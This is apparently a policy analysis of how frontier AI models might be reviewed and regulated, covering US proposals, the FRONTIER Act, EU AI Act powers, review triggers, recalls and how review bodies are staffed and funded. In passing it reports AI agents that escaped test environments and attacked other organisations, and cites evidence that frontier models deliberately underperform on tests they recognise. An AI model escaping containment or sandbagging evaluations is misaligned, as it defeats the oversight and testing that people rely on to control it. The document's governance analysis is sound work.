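The Standards Body would also depend on perhaps half a dozen companies for its funding, and during the voluntary phase any of them could leave and stop paying a sizeable share. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, so it can lose any one of them without much damage to its budget. FINRA also relies on an experienced government agency that can reject its rules. Hassabis calls for federal oversight but does not name the overseer. That overseer would need enough technical staff to recognise a bad test, so industry funding would reduce the government's need for scarce experts but not remove it.

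The Council proposal would have industry pay for shared testing equipment and software, perhaps through the engineering consortium MLCommons, but no AI company's money would go towards deciding what "safe" and "tested" mean. This seems sensible, because a company gains much more from influencing the pass mark than from paying for the computers that run the test. Somebody would still have to find public or charitable money for the standards work every year.

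Hassabis also wants the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough. FINRA offers little precedent for that. In his September essay, Amodei also calls for coordinated limits on the pace of development, but warns that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support.

### An evaluator that cannot block

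OpenAI wants Congress to make CAISI permanent and eventually require it to evaluate the most capable models before public release. CAISI would test what a model could do and how well its safeguards worked, then recommend changes. The developer, not CAISI, would decide whether to launch, but would have to publish the findings and explain its response.

The blueprint would first build up CAISI, giving it secure funding, access to classified computers and freedom to hire quickly at competitive salaries. Its director would report to the commerce secretary or another senior cabinet official. Evaluations would become mandatory only when the office had enough expertise and capacity. This order reduces the risk of a review body opening before it can do the work, but it leaves the most important duty, mandatory evaluation, without a start date.

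One argument for withholding a veto is that an administration could not easily use an advisory office to punish a company, since the worst the office could do is produce an unfavourable report. Publication might still put some pressure on developers, because a bank deciding whether to buy access to a model would probably want to know if the developer had refused to add a safeguard that federal testers recommended. The developer would have the duty to disclose findings, so officials could not suppress one simply by telling CAISI to stop publishing, as they reportedly told it to in 2026.

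The weak point of OpenAI's proposal is its deadline. If CAISI failed to finish in time because of "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints", the developer could release the model without penalty. Like De Mooy's proposal for the government's 30-day review, this default would stop an agency from blocking a model by doing nothing. But it would also make the quality of review depend on CAISI's budget. If Congress underfunded the office or an administration left posts empty, the mandatory evaluation could become just a waiting period. The rule also has no exception for delays caused by the developer, such as late answers to questions. It could easily be improved by pausing the deadline in such cases and requiring the developer to tell customers that the evaluation was incomplete.

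The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, points out that most of what OpenAI's regime would need to work does not exist yet, including threshold definitions and the institutions that would do the assessing. Policymakers, rather than OpenAI, would have to do much of that work. The institute also sharply contrasts OpenAI's evaluator, which cannot block a release, with the government power in Anthropic's framework.

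Congress has taken a step towards the foundation OpenAI describes. On 25 June the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would put CAISI into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

A test before public release would miss harm that begins inside the company, as happened when OpenAI's agents broke into other systems during internal tests. To address this, the blueprint separately proposes that CAISI certify private assessors to check the largest developers periodically. These checks would prioritize powerful models in internal use and progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.

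### Supervisors inside the company

That incident was one of two reasons Amodei gave in September for going further than the June proposal. The other was that AI had begun to speed up AI research across the industry. He now wanted developers to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up, and he wanted outsiders to verify that they did.

The outsiders would be embedded evaluators from organisations such as METR. They would check whether a company was following its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains its models and the finished products. Anthropic committed to the arrangement without waiting for competitors, and *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) described the access as permanent. The work had begun by November, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei,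 2026).

This form went from proposal to practice faster than any other because it needed only the company's permission. Embedded evaluators should also learn things that a 30-day test cannot reveal, since they can watch a training run go wrong or ask an engineer why a safety check did not happen. A tester who receives a nearly finished model has to infer such things from its behaviour, which may not be possible.

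Amodei cites banking as a precedent, since bank supervisors sometimes work on site alongside employees. The Federal Reserve has legal powers over the banks it examines, and a bank cannot remove its examiners. METR's staff would also work on site, but they would be there because Anthropic agreed to have them. Even if the company kept its promise for years, the evaluators might hesitate to publish something that could make the next agreement harder to reach.

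The arrangement would be more like bank supervision if its funding did not depend on the company and it were connected to someone who can stop a release. Anthropic's June framework supports part of this by recommending government or pooled funding, so that evaluators do not depend financially on any one developer. It also raises the possibility of a waiting period before evaluators can take jobs in the industry.

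*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes stricter rules for private verifiers. Developers would pay all examination fees into a fund run by the regulator, which would pass the money on to the verifiers. A cap would limit how much of a verifier's revenue could come from one developer. Verifiers would also have to rotate between companies, which seems especially important for people who would otherwise spend years working alongside the staff they judge.

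Evaluators would not need a veto. A veto might make them less useful, because engineers would have more reason to hide problems from someone who could cancel their launch. Under Anthropic's existing policy, an outside reviewer can object publicly, but the chief executive can release the model anyway. If the law required evaluators to report any imminent danger to an official who could suspend the release, their objections would carry more weight, and the decision would still rest with someone accountable for it.

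### Government examiners under ARI's blueprint

ARI would give the supervisors' job to the government from the start. A standing team modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks would examine each developer's safety practices, while a separate federal team tested its models. The scheme would cover only companies that had trained, or started training, a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations and that had spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

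The examiners would have two questions to answer: whether a developer was following its own safety framework, and whether the framework met federal minimum standards. ARI would let accredited private verifiers help with the first question if a healthy market for them emerged, but would never delegate the second. The change would happen in three phases:

1. Government examiners do all the work.
2. For each type of risk, the government and one private verifier chosen by the developer both examine the company.
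3. Two private verifiers examine the company, one chosen by the developer and the other assigned by the government.

Even in the final phase, government examiners would do some examinations of every type to keep their skill at spotting poor private work. This is a good answer to a common problem with outsourcing, in which an agency gradually loses the ability to judge its contractors.

ARI's emergency power is also more tightly limited than the power Lutnick used. Senior officials named in the law could immediately halt a model's development, internal use or release, or recall the model. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Lutnick's directive lasted eighteen days before he withdrew it, whereas under ARI's rule the government would have had to take its evidence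 to a judge by the following Monday to keep the order in force.

ARI says that the government probably cannot keep examining every developer continuously as the number of companies and models grows. If no private market developed, the blueprint would depend on a large team of specialists whom the government would have to hire away from AI companies. The law would also expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, which would force a review of its performance but give the industry a set date to plan its lobbying around.

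### The bills in Congress

Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act on 4 June. It was a 269-page discussion draft, intended to gather comments before they introduced a bill, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). The evaluators would be independent verification organizations (IVOs), private assessors licensed by the government. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the draft borrows heavily from state laws and most closely resembles the Illinois law requiring third-party audits.

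The draft would also have overridden some state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

In July Obernolte put the frontier-model provisions into a separate bill (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) assigns evaluation to two kinds of outside reviewer. A developer that has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and has more than $50 million in revenue must hire an auditor every year to check whether it follows its own safety framework. A developer with $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue must also hire an IVO to judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. The IVO reports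 at least every six months and covers the company's internal use of its models as well as public releases.

The Commerce Department would license the IVOs through a new under secretary for AI security. To launch a model, a developer would only have to publish a report on it by the time of launch. The bill does not require government testing or a passing grade before release.

The commerce secretary would have the power to stop a model. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the secretary within 72 hours, but the secretary could act without a referral. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The secretary could restrict or suspend a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding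 of imminent risk. A final order would need written reasons and would last 90 days, but could be renewed.

The secretary would have to consult the under secretary but could overrule that official, whom the secretary also appoints. The IVOs would have some independence, but the person acting on their findings would therefore have very little. In effect, the bill leaves the power with the commerce secretary, as in June, and adds deadlines, a hearing and judicial review of final orders.

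Another clause, which could matter more than any of these, makes the emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to stop an order that relied on another law. The clause looks like a response to June's export-control letter, but it might not have prevented that letter. Lutnick's letter cited the risk of military-intelligence use, which the government could argue is a different ground from catastrophic risk. The administration's later account, that someone had got Fable to make a cyber weapon work, fits the bill's definition of catastrophic risk much better. A court would have to decide which explanation counted.

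The proposals also differ on state law. The FRONTIER Act would indefinitely bar states from imposing their own rules on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. OpenAI also wants a single federal system for frontier safety. Anthropic would accept a federal override of state laws only if the federal regime were at least as strong as the toughest measures in Anthropic's own framework, and ARI would leave states free to demand more. If the FRONTIER Act passed and the Commerce Department was slow to license IVOs, state audits could end well before federal ones began. The bill gives the department 180 days to write the licensing rules, and gives the largest developers up to a year after the first suitable licence is issued to hire an IVO.

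Obernolte introduced the bill on 23 July as H.R. 9925, with five original cosponsors from both parties (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). A month later, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was pressing for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models after the OpenAI incident (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

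### The administration's plans since July

The White House also considered an industry-funded body. On 17 July, three days after Hassabis's essay proposed one, Bloomberg reported, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, that officials were reviewing a FINRA-style plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was involved in developing. The August framework instead left reviews to administration officials.

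In September President Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei says it advocated industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which suggests a company could break it without legal consequences.

A task force called the Super Intelligence Force now has the job of making the accord more definite. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), it adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle the technology. That period ends on 12 February 2027, after the date by which Hassabis hoped to have a Standards Body running.

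Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force and will help run a working group on the accord. Emil Michael, an under secretary of defence, will build a system for developers to warn the government about breaches, jailbreaks and other problems. The task force also agreed to ask the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models.

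Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports, inadequate fixes or "a failure to take responsibility", according to Stan. But the White House said the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. Without them, the government would have to back up that warning with powers it already had, such as the export controls it used in June.

In November Amodei outlined what a law might contain. The new essay keeps mandatory risk assessment, testing and auditing, and proposes adding embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier generally. If Congress required embedded evaluators, Anthropic's would no longer need the company's invitation. Lawmakers would still have to decide who pays the evaluators and who must act when they find something dangerous.

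## What triggers a review and what the reviewers can order

A review body needs a rule for which models it may examine and a list of what it may order afterwards. The European Union has both in its AI Act, although it has so far used only the mildest of its powers. American proposals disagree about which models should be reviewed, and many are vague about what reviewers could order.

### Triggers based on computing power

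Lawmakers often use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to decide which models a rule covers. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high impact capabilities", which brings extra duties to assess and reduce its risks. American proposals, including ARI's blueprint and the Great American AI Act, set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would face the extra duties in Europe but fall outside ARI's scheme.

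A developer can calculate training compute before training starts, and it cannot reach the threshold without a lot of expensive hardware. But compute is only an indirect measure of danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that worked through problems before answering. It beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although its training almost certainly used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Models of this kind also improve when they use more computation while answering, which a training threshold doesn't count. A developer could also run dozens of small models together, each below the threshold.

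The rules for counting operations leave more room for avoidance. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and 5 × 10²⁵ to generate its synthetic training data. The model stays under the American threshold if the law counts only the training, but exceeds it, at 1.2 × 10²⁶, if the law counts both. Ball and Ramakrishnan list similar questions about training runs that fail and restart, and models that keep learning while in use. Lawmakers can settle each question, but developers near the threshold will then plan their training around the answers.

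Regulators may also struggle to check the figures. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complain that the EU's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They ask for the capacity to verify claims about compute.

A fixed threshold also covers too many models as hardware gets cheaper. In April 2026 Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass 10²⁵ within months. The Act requires the European Commission, the EU's executive, to update the threshold when necessary, but it had not yet committed to doing so. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, had already reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare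 local firms. Experts including Yoshua Bengio supported a revision that would also let developers rebut the presumption. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the Commission's model evaluation unit had 36 staff in July. A threshold that covers dozens of unremarkable models could leave them little time for the dangerous ones.

### Triggers based on capability

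A capability test, such as the classified test of hacking in the US executive order, measures danger more directly than a compute threshold. It could bring a small but capable model like o1-mini under review. The EU uses capability as a backstop to its compute threshold, so the Commission can decide that a model below the threshold has capabilities or impact equivalent to those of models above it.

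However, test scores are available only after a model has been trained. De Mooy wants developers to be able to predict before a training run ends whether a review will follow, which is hard if a test score is the trigger. Staff may also be using a dangerous model in-house by the time anyone tests it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that if finding a dangerous ability brings a company under regulation, the company has a reason not to look for one. A review body could reduce this problem by running the test itself on every major model from the leading developers, but it would first need a way to decide which developers count as leading.

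### Triggers based on the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies, for example any that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. Spending changes more slowly than model design, and an accountant can check it. Regulating companies also covers dangers that a review of one model would miss. For example, a company could guard a valuable training method badly, or combine a capable agent with a weaker model that can explain how to make a biological weapon. The FRONTIER Act already uses spending and revenue to decide which developers need outside reviewers.

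A company could try to get under the limit by dividing its spending among affiliates, so the law would have to count related companies together. Cheaper methods are harder to deal with, because a billion-dollar trigger would not cover a small laboratory that matched last year's best model for $50 million. ARI would cover only developers that exceed both a compute threshold and a spending threshold, which spares small firms but lets a developer avoid review by falling below either one. ARI would have the regulator reassess the compute threshold on a fixed cycle and eventually adopt a definition based on capabilities.

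A spending test also doesn't determine when a particular model needs a decision. The most sensible design probably uses all three triggers for different purposes. Spending would determine which companies must report to the review body, compute when they must give notice of a training run, and capability tests how thorough the review is before release. The body would also need the power to review a model that none of these rules covered.

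### Changes after approval

An approval applies only to the model that the reviewers saw. Further training can make a model much better at hacking, even with relatively little compute. A model that could only describe an attack may be able to carry one out once it has tools such as a web browser and a command line.

Wider access can raise the risk even if the model stays the same. Suppose one user in 100,000 would misuse it. A preview with 10,000 users would probably include no such person, but a public launch to 100 million would include about a thousand.

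De Mooy would take account of changes made after training, how a developer releases a model and how many people it reaches. She also points out that current laws attach duties to individual models, although some risks come from agents that call on one another and share tools. A business that builds such a system from approved models might need a separate review.

Because repeating the whole review for every update would be unworkable, a review body could require developers to report material changes and rerun a short set of the original tests. It would open a full review only if a score rose by more than a margin fixed in advance, or if the model gained a new kind of tool or audience. ARI has a similar rule for one risk, requiring developers to tell the government within four business days of discovering a material change in how far AI has automated their research.

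### A closed list of decisions

De Mooy wants every review to end in one of five decisions, each with written reasons tied to published standards. The model could proceed, proceed with conditions, go to a limited group, wait for more evidence, or be restricted under a named legal power. The last category covers refusal, suspension and recall, which have very different consequences for a developer, so listing them separately gives seven possible decisions.

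| Decision | When it would fit | What would end or change it |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | The model and its safeguards meet the published standard. | A material change or a serious incident |
| Proceed with conditions | A specific safeguard would deal with the risk. | Proof that the safeguard works, or a breach |
| Limited release | Some users need the model, but general access is too risky for now. | A decision on wider access by a fixed date |
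| Delay for named evidence | One identifiable test or document is missing. | Delivery of the evidence, or a fixed date |
| Refuse | The risk is too high even with the safeguards running. | A new application with a changed model |
| Suspend | An urgent warning concerns a model already in use. | Automatic expiry within days, unless a court or a full decision extends it |
| Recall | An investigation confirms the danger. | Proof that the developer has met stated conditions |

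A closed list of orders limits what officials can demand. If a government wanted a company to change a chatbot's political answers, the list would not include an order for that. Conditional approval is the weak point, because a reviewer could make almost any demand a condition. The law would have to limit conditions to those that address risks found in the tests.

Delay needs a similar limit. Under ARI's blueprint, when a developer and the government disagree about whether a protection is good enough, development or deployment stops until they resolve the dispute. This is safe, but it gives the examiners little reason to hurry. If they had to specify what evidence is missing and when they will decide, the developer would know what to produce, and an official could not delay a launch just by remaining unconvinced.

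### The review clock

A 30-day review can last much longer if its start date is undefined. De Mooy notes that for GPT-5.6, nobody had defined when the review period began, what would justify extending it, or what would happen when it expired.

The review period should probably start when the developer has delivered the required documents and working access to the model. If the reviewer alone decides when a submission is complete, it can postpone the start by asking for one more document. Requiring the reviewer to list everything missing by a short deadline would prevent that. The reviewer should not be able to extend its own deadline, but another official or a court could allow one extension, for a stated reason and a fixed time.

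The EU's Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755 (2026), for example, sets detailed procedural rules. Time limits start on the working day after the event that triggers them. A document counts as received only when the Commission acknowledges it, and a file containing a virus does not count as received. A company that needs more time must ask before its deadline passes and give reasons, and the Commission decides whether to grant it. These limits mostly bind the companies. The regulation sets no deadline for the Commission to finish an evaluation, but the Commission generally has only five years to impose a fine. Its own investigative steps can restart that period, up to a maximum of ten years.

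When a deadline passes without a decision, the law can treat silence as permission, as De Mooy and OpenAI propose, or as refusal. Treating silence as permission stops an agency from blocking a product through neglect, but the public bears the risk if the agency is short of staff. If silence means refusal, no model can be released without review, but every delay hurts the developer and its customers, and a hostile administration can stop a launch without having to defend a decision.

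The better default depends on whether a mistake can be undone. Developers can switch off hosted models after release, so default release seems reasonable for most hosted models, as long as testing continues. Default refusal makes more sense for downloadable weights, and perhaps for a hosted model that has already failed a preliminary test for catastrophic risk. Open-weight developers would reasonably object that a slow agency could keep them out of the market indefinitely. They would need a firm limit on the length of review and a court that could order the agency to decide.

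Developers of general-purpose AI models can release them in the EU without the European Commission's permission, but the Commission can intervene before or after release.

### A recall, step by step

Suppose a bank's security team finds that a popular hosted model will write working attacks on payment software if a user divides the request into harmless-looking pieces. The team needs somewhere to report it. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on other firms' models. In this example, the review body would pass the report to the developer and ask an independent tester to reproduce the attack.

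If the attack works, the body suspends only as much of the service as is needed to remove the danger. That might mean blocking code generation while leaving the rest of the model running. The body should also check that the developer can carry out the order as written. Anthropic could not do so when the government barred foreigners from Fable 5.

Under ARI's 72-hour rule, the suspension, which starts at noon on Monday, would lapse at noon on Thursday unless the government had asked a court to extend it. If it had, the suspension would stay in force until the court ruled or a fixed period ended, whichever came first, so the government could not use a slow court to turn an emergency order into a permanent ban. The rule must also bar officials from reissuing the same order without new evidence, or they could renew a suspension every three days.

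Customers should hear of an order when the developer has to act on it. De Mooy describes how universities, health systems and banks learned without warning this summer that a government decision could cut off an important supplier. A useful notice would list the affected versions and functions, give the expiry date and suggest a replacement. It could leave out the attack technique until the developer had fixed the flaw. Customers with agents partway through a long task might also need a short period to save their work, if the danger allowed it.

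The obvious replacement is the developer's previous model, provided the developer has kept it running and someone has checked that it doesn't have the same flaw. Even a safe older model may break software that customers have built around the new one, so hospitals and banks would be wise to test their fallback before they need it.

If the investigation confirms the danger and the developer hasn't fixed it, the suspension becomes a recall with written conditions for restoring access. For example, an outside tester might have to find that a new filter stops at least 99% of attempts to use the technique while blocking no more than 0.5% of ordinary coding requests. The second requirement prevents the developer from meeting the first by blocking almost everything. Access could return in stages, starting with customers who defend critical systems.

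### Weights that anyone can download

None of this works for weights that people have already downloaded, because the developer has no control over their copies. A review body could still order several things:

- The developer could have to remove the official download, stop issuing updates and submit its next open model for review before release.
- Hosting sites and cloud companies within the body's jurisdiction could have to stop offering the model.
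- The developer could have to share its test results with security teams, so that they could fix the weaknesses the model is good at exploiting.

These orders would make the model harder to find and give defenders some time, but they would do little to stop an attacker who already had a copy. American officials might also lack the legal power to issue some of them. LawAI, a legal research institute, explains in a memo on existing federal powers that export rules generally do not cover software released to the public without limits on passing it on. An export-control letter like the one Anthropic received would therefore probably not work against published weights. Congress would have to grant another power, and the body would have to use it before publication for it to do much good.

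### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. A case can start with an alert from a scientific panel, for which the Commission has recruited 60 independent experts. Under Article 90, the panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the "systemic risk" category, which carries extra duties. The alert must give the facts and the reasons. The panel's rules, as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), require a majority of all members to vote for it, which means 31 experts if every seat is filled. The Commission may then investigate after informing a board of member-state representatives, but it does not have to.

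The Commission can also act without an alert. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information, and it can fine a company for misleading answers. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model, either directly or through independent experts, if the information is not enough to judge the company's compliance or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk. The July regulation allows these evaluators access to the weights, the computers that host the model and anything else the developer's employees can see. The Commission can also make the developer turn off logs that would record what the evaluators are testing.

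The strongest powers are in Article 93, which allows the Commission to "request" that a company comply with certain duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A recital to the Act, as reproduced by Springlex (2024), describes these requests as a way of enforcing the law, and the Commission can impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover.

Oddly, the article requires the Commission to have carried out an evaluation that raised "serious and substantiated concern" before it asks a company to reduce a risk, but not before a recall. A recall only has to meet the general requirement that a measure be "necessary and appropriate". A court might well expect at least as much evidence for a recall as for a milder measure, but the text does not clearly require it.

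A company can avoid a formal order by offering commitments during talks with the AI Office. The Commission can make those commitments binding and drop the matter. Under the July regulation, it can reopen the proceedings if the company breaks its commitments, if the original information was misleading, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly.

The 2026 amendments to the AI Act seem not to have changed these powers. The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July labels passages that the amending law changed, and Articles 91 to 93 have no such labels. The more important change is in the July regulation, under which the Commission may order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act. The regulation sets no time limit on such an order, whereas ARI's limit is 72 hours. Articles 90 to 93 do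 not mention interim measures, so a developer that received an order might ask a court whether the Commission could give itself this power in a procedural regulation.

So far, the European Commission appears to have used only its power to request information. It calls informal compliance talks its "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that this was the first use of the enforcement powers and said the requests covered security, safety and copyright. On 11 September a Commission spokesman warned that it could recall models "in extreme cases", as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

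The most likely test of the stronger powers concerns AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic that broke out of test environments and attacked other organisations. In October the Commission asked both companies for information. According to Uuk, it asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies have changed since. Formal proceedings could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies.

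The Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and the agents escaped during tests. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised this doubt in October. Bloomberg's sources thought the escapes could still count as a failure to assess risk properly. If the exemption does apply, the Commission could not intervene when a developer uses a dangerous model in its own laboratory. ARI closes this gap by counting internal use as deployment.

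## Members, appointments and funding

The people best able to judge frontier models have often worked for the companies that build them, or hope to. A review body that excluded everyone with such ties would lose much of the expertise it needs, but if it ignored the ties, it could fill up with developers' former and future employees. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that no set of rules makes reviewers completely independent, but think good rules can reduce the dependence and make it easier to see.

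### Members who decide and staff who test

A body that can delay or recall models needs several kinds of knowledge:

- Experts in model evaluation know how tests can mislead. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, cites evidence that frontier models can deliberately underperform on tests they recognise.
- Security specialists can judge a model's hacking ability and protect the body's own files from spies.
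- Biologists can tell whether an answer would really help someone make a pathogen or only repeats a textbook.
- Lawyers can keep orders within the body's powers and write reasons that survive a court challenge.
- Hospitals, banks and other users know what a sudden recall would do to them, and people whom a model has harmed know what a careless release can do.

Few people have more than one or two of these skills. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier add in *How to design an AI ethics board* that part-time members have less time for complex cases, but qualified people willing to work full-time are hard to find and expensive.

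Dividing the work solves much of this problem. A small group of members, perhaps part-time, would make the decisions, and full-time staff would test the models and prepare the cases. The body could then apply strict rules to the members and looser ones to the staff. A retired judge or a professor of virology would lose little by giving up any prospect of an AI job. A good tester needs recent experience with frontier models, so the body might have to hire an engineer who left OpenAI last year and assign that person to other companies' models.

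Members who can't interpret an evaluation may approve whatever the staff recommend. At least two members should know enough to challenge the staff, so that the body still has one if the other has to sit out a case. Members also need money to order a second test from outsiders.

### Separate staff, managers and money

At NASA, a separate team with its own managers and budget checks software whose failure could kill astronauts. Rosenbacke and colleagues say AI reviewers would need the same technical, managerial and financial independence.

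Each kind of independence protects against a different problem. Testers who choose their own methods are less likely to share the developer's blind spots. If they have their own managers, the developer can't tell them to skip a test or impose a deadline. If they have a separate budget, they don't need to fear losing their funding over a bad result.

CAISI has all three kinds of independence from developers, but much less from the government, which pays for it and reportedly told it to stop publishing its findings. It also depends on developers for access to their models.

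### Appointing and removing members

No person, company or government should be able to choose a majority of the members. Mehta warns that officials could use a safety body to retaliate against a developer that had fallen out of political favour, which is a realistic worry after the administration's feud with Anthropic. On a seven-member body, the government might choose two members, scientific academies two and consumer groups two, and those six would elect a seventh as chair.

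Divided appointments can still fail. An official who dislikes the body can leave seats empty until too few members remain to vote. The sitting members could fill any seat left vacant for 90 days, although people who choose their own colleagues often choose people like themselves. Appointers can also trade favours, each accepting the other's weak candidate. An American federal agency would have less freedom over appointments, because the Constitution doesn't let Congress or private groups appoint officials who exercise federal enforcement powers, but outsiders could still draw up shortlists.

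Fixed terms make it harder to punish members for an unpopular decision, and staggered terms stop a new government from replacing everyone at once. But short terms give little protection. If seven members serve staggered three-year terms, two or three seats come up every year, so anyone who controlled the appointments could fill four seats, a majority, within two years. With seven-year terms and one vacancy a year, filling a majority would take about four years.

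Renewable terms create another problem, since a member who wants to stay has a reason to please whoever grants the renewal. A single long term avoids this, but the member's technical knowledge may be badly out of date by the end. That matters less if the staff keep theirs current.

Under a for-cause rule, members can be removed for misconduct but not for their decisions. Schuett and colleagues recommend also requiring a special majority for removal. The rule works only if it defines misconduct narrowly and someone impartial applies it. Such a rule is also vulnerable to legal challenge at an American agency, because the Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's power to protect agency heads from dismissal by the president.

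### Conflicts of interest

Disclosure is the easiest safeguard to adopt and probably the weakest. Members and staff would publish a list of their past employers, investments and private meetings with developers. The public would then know about conflicts of interest, but a member with one could still vote.

Recusal, in which a member with a conflict of interest sits out the case, works badly for shareholders because the developers compete with one another. A member with Anthropic shares might gain if the body delayed an OpenAI model, so sitting out only Anthropic's cases would not be enough. Owning shares in any leading developer should probably disqualify a person from membership. A past job with no remaining financial stake is less of a problem, and a few years of recusal from that company's cases may be enough.

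Mehta would allow developers' current technical staff to rotate through the groups that respond to safety reports, subject to recusal. They would bring the most recent knowledge, but they would also learn about their competitors' weaknesses. It seems better to have them advise on test methods than to show them a rival's results.

A cooling-off period bars reviewers from working for a developer for some time after they leave the review body. Mehta wants one, as do Rosenbacke and colleagues. If the period is too short, a company can promise a reviewer a job when it ends. If it covers only employment, the company can hire the reviewer as a consultant. A long ban that also covers consulting closes those gaps but makes recruitment harder, since good testers could earn much more at a developer. The body could pay former staff part of their salary while they wait, which would be expensive but might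 be the only way to recruit people in mid-career.

### Levies and caps

A developer that pays its own reviewer can stop paying. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite Enron, which paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen millions to audit its books before both companies collapsed. Under a pooled levy, every large developer pays into a common fund, and someone other than the developers decides how to spend it. The levy has to be compulsory, or a company that disliked a decision could leave the pool. Public funding avoids dependence on developers, but legislators can cut the budget of a body whose decisions they dislike.

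A cap on each contributor's share limits the damage any one can do by withholding payment, but it is awkward in an industry with so few large companies. If a body needs $50 million a year and charges developers in proportion to revenue, the two largest might owe 40% and 30%. A 20% cap would reduce their combined payments from $35 million to $20 million, leaving $15 million to raise elsewhere.

A cap also does nothing about interests that the contributors share. Five developers paying 20% each would fund the whole body, and all five might prefer lenient tests.

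### The term sheet of October 2026

Rosenbacke and colleagues combine several of these safeguards in a term sheet for a new independent body. Developers, investors and companies that use AI would explain publicly who can stop a risky decision, who outside the organisation checks it, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check. The body would judge these answers about governance but not test models.

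The body would look for four things in each answer: a named person responsible for the decision, a date, a number that others can measure, and a stopping mechanism that someone has used or tested, or an admission that nobody has. It would publish its judgements with reasons, but it would not issue certificates and could not block anything.

The main rules on members and money are:

- There would be five to seven members. They would include people from AI safety research, public health or a similar field, institutional investment, law or supervision, and an industry that uses AI.
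- No developer or fund that the body judges could have a seat.
- Members would serve fixed three-year terms, and only a majority of the other members could remove one.
- Developers and asset owners would pay a levy into a pool under independent management, with no contributor providing more than 20%.
- The body would secure two years of funding before publishing its first judgement. Funders could see a judgement early only if it concerned them.

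The two years of funding are a good idea, because the body could survive for a while after angering a contributor. The cap is less robust, because it requires at least five contributors. If there were exactly five and one left, the other four would exceed the cap even with equal shares of 25%. Adding asset owners makes it easier to find enough contributors, but many asset owners hold shares in the developers.

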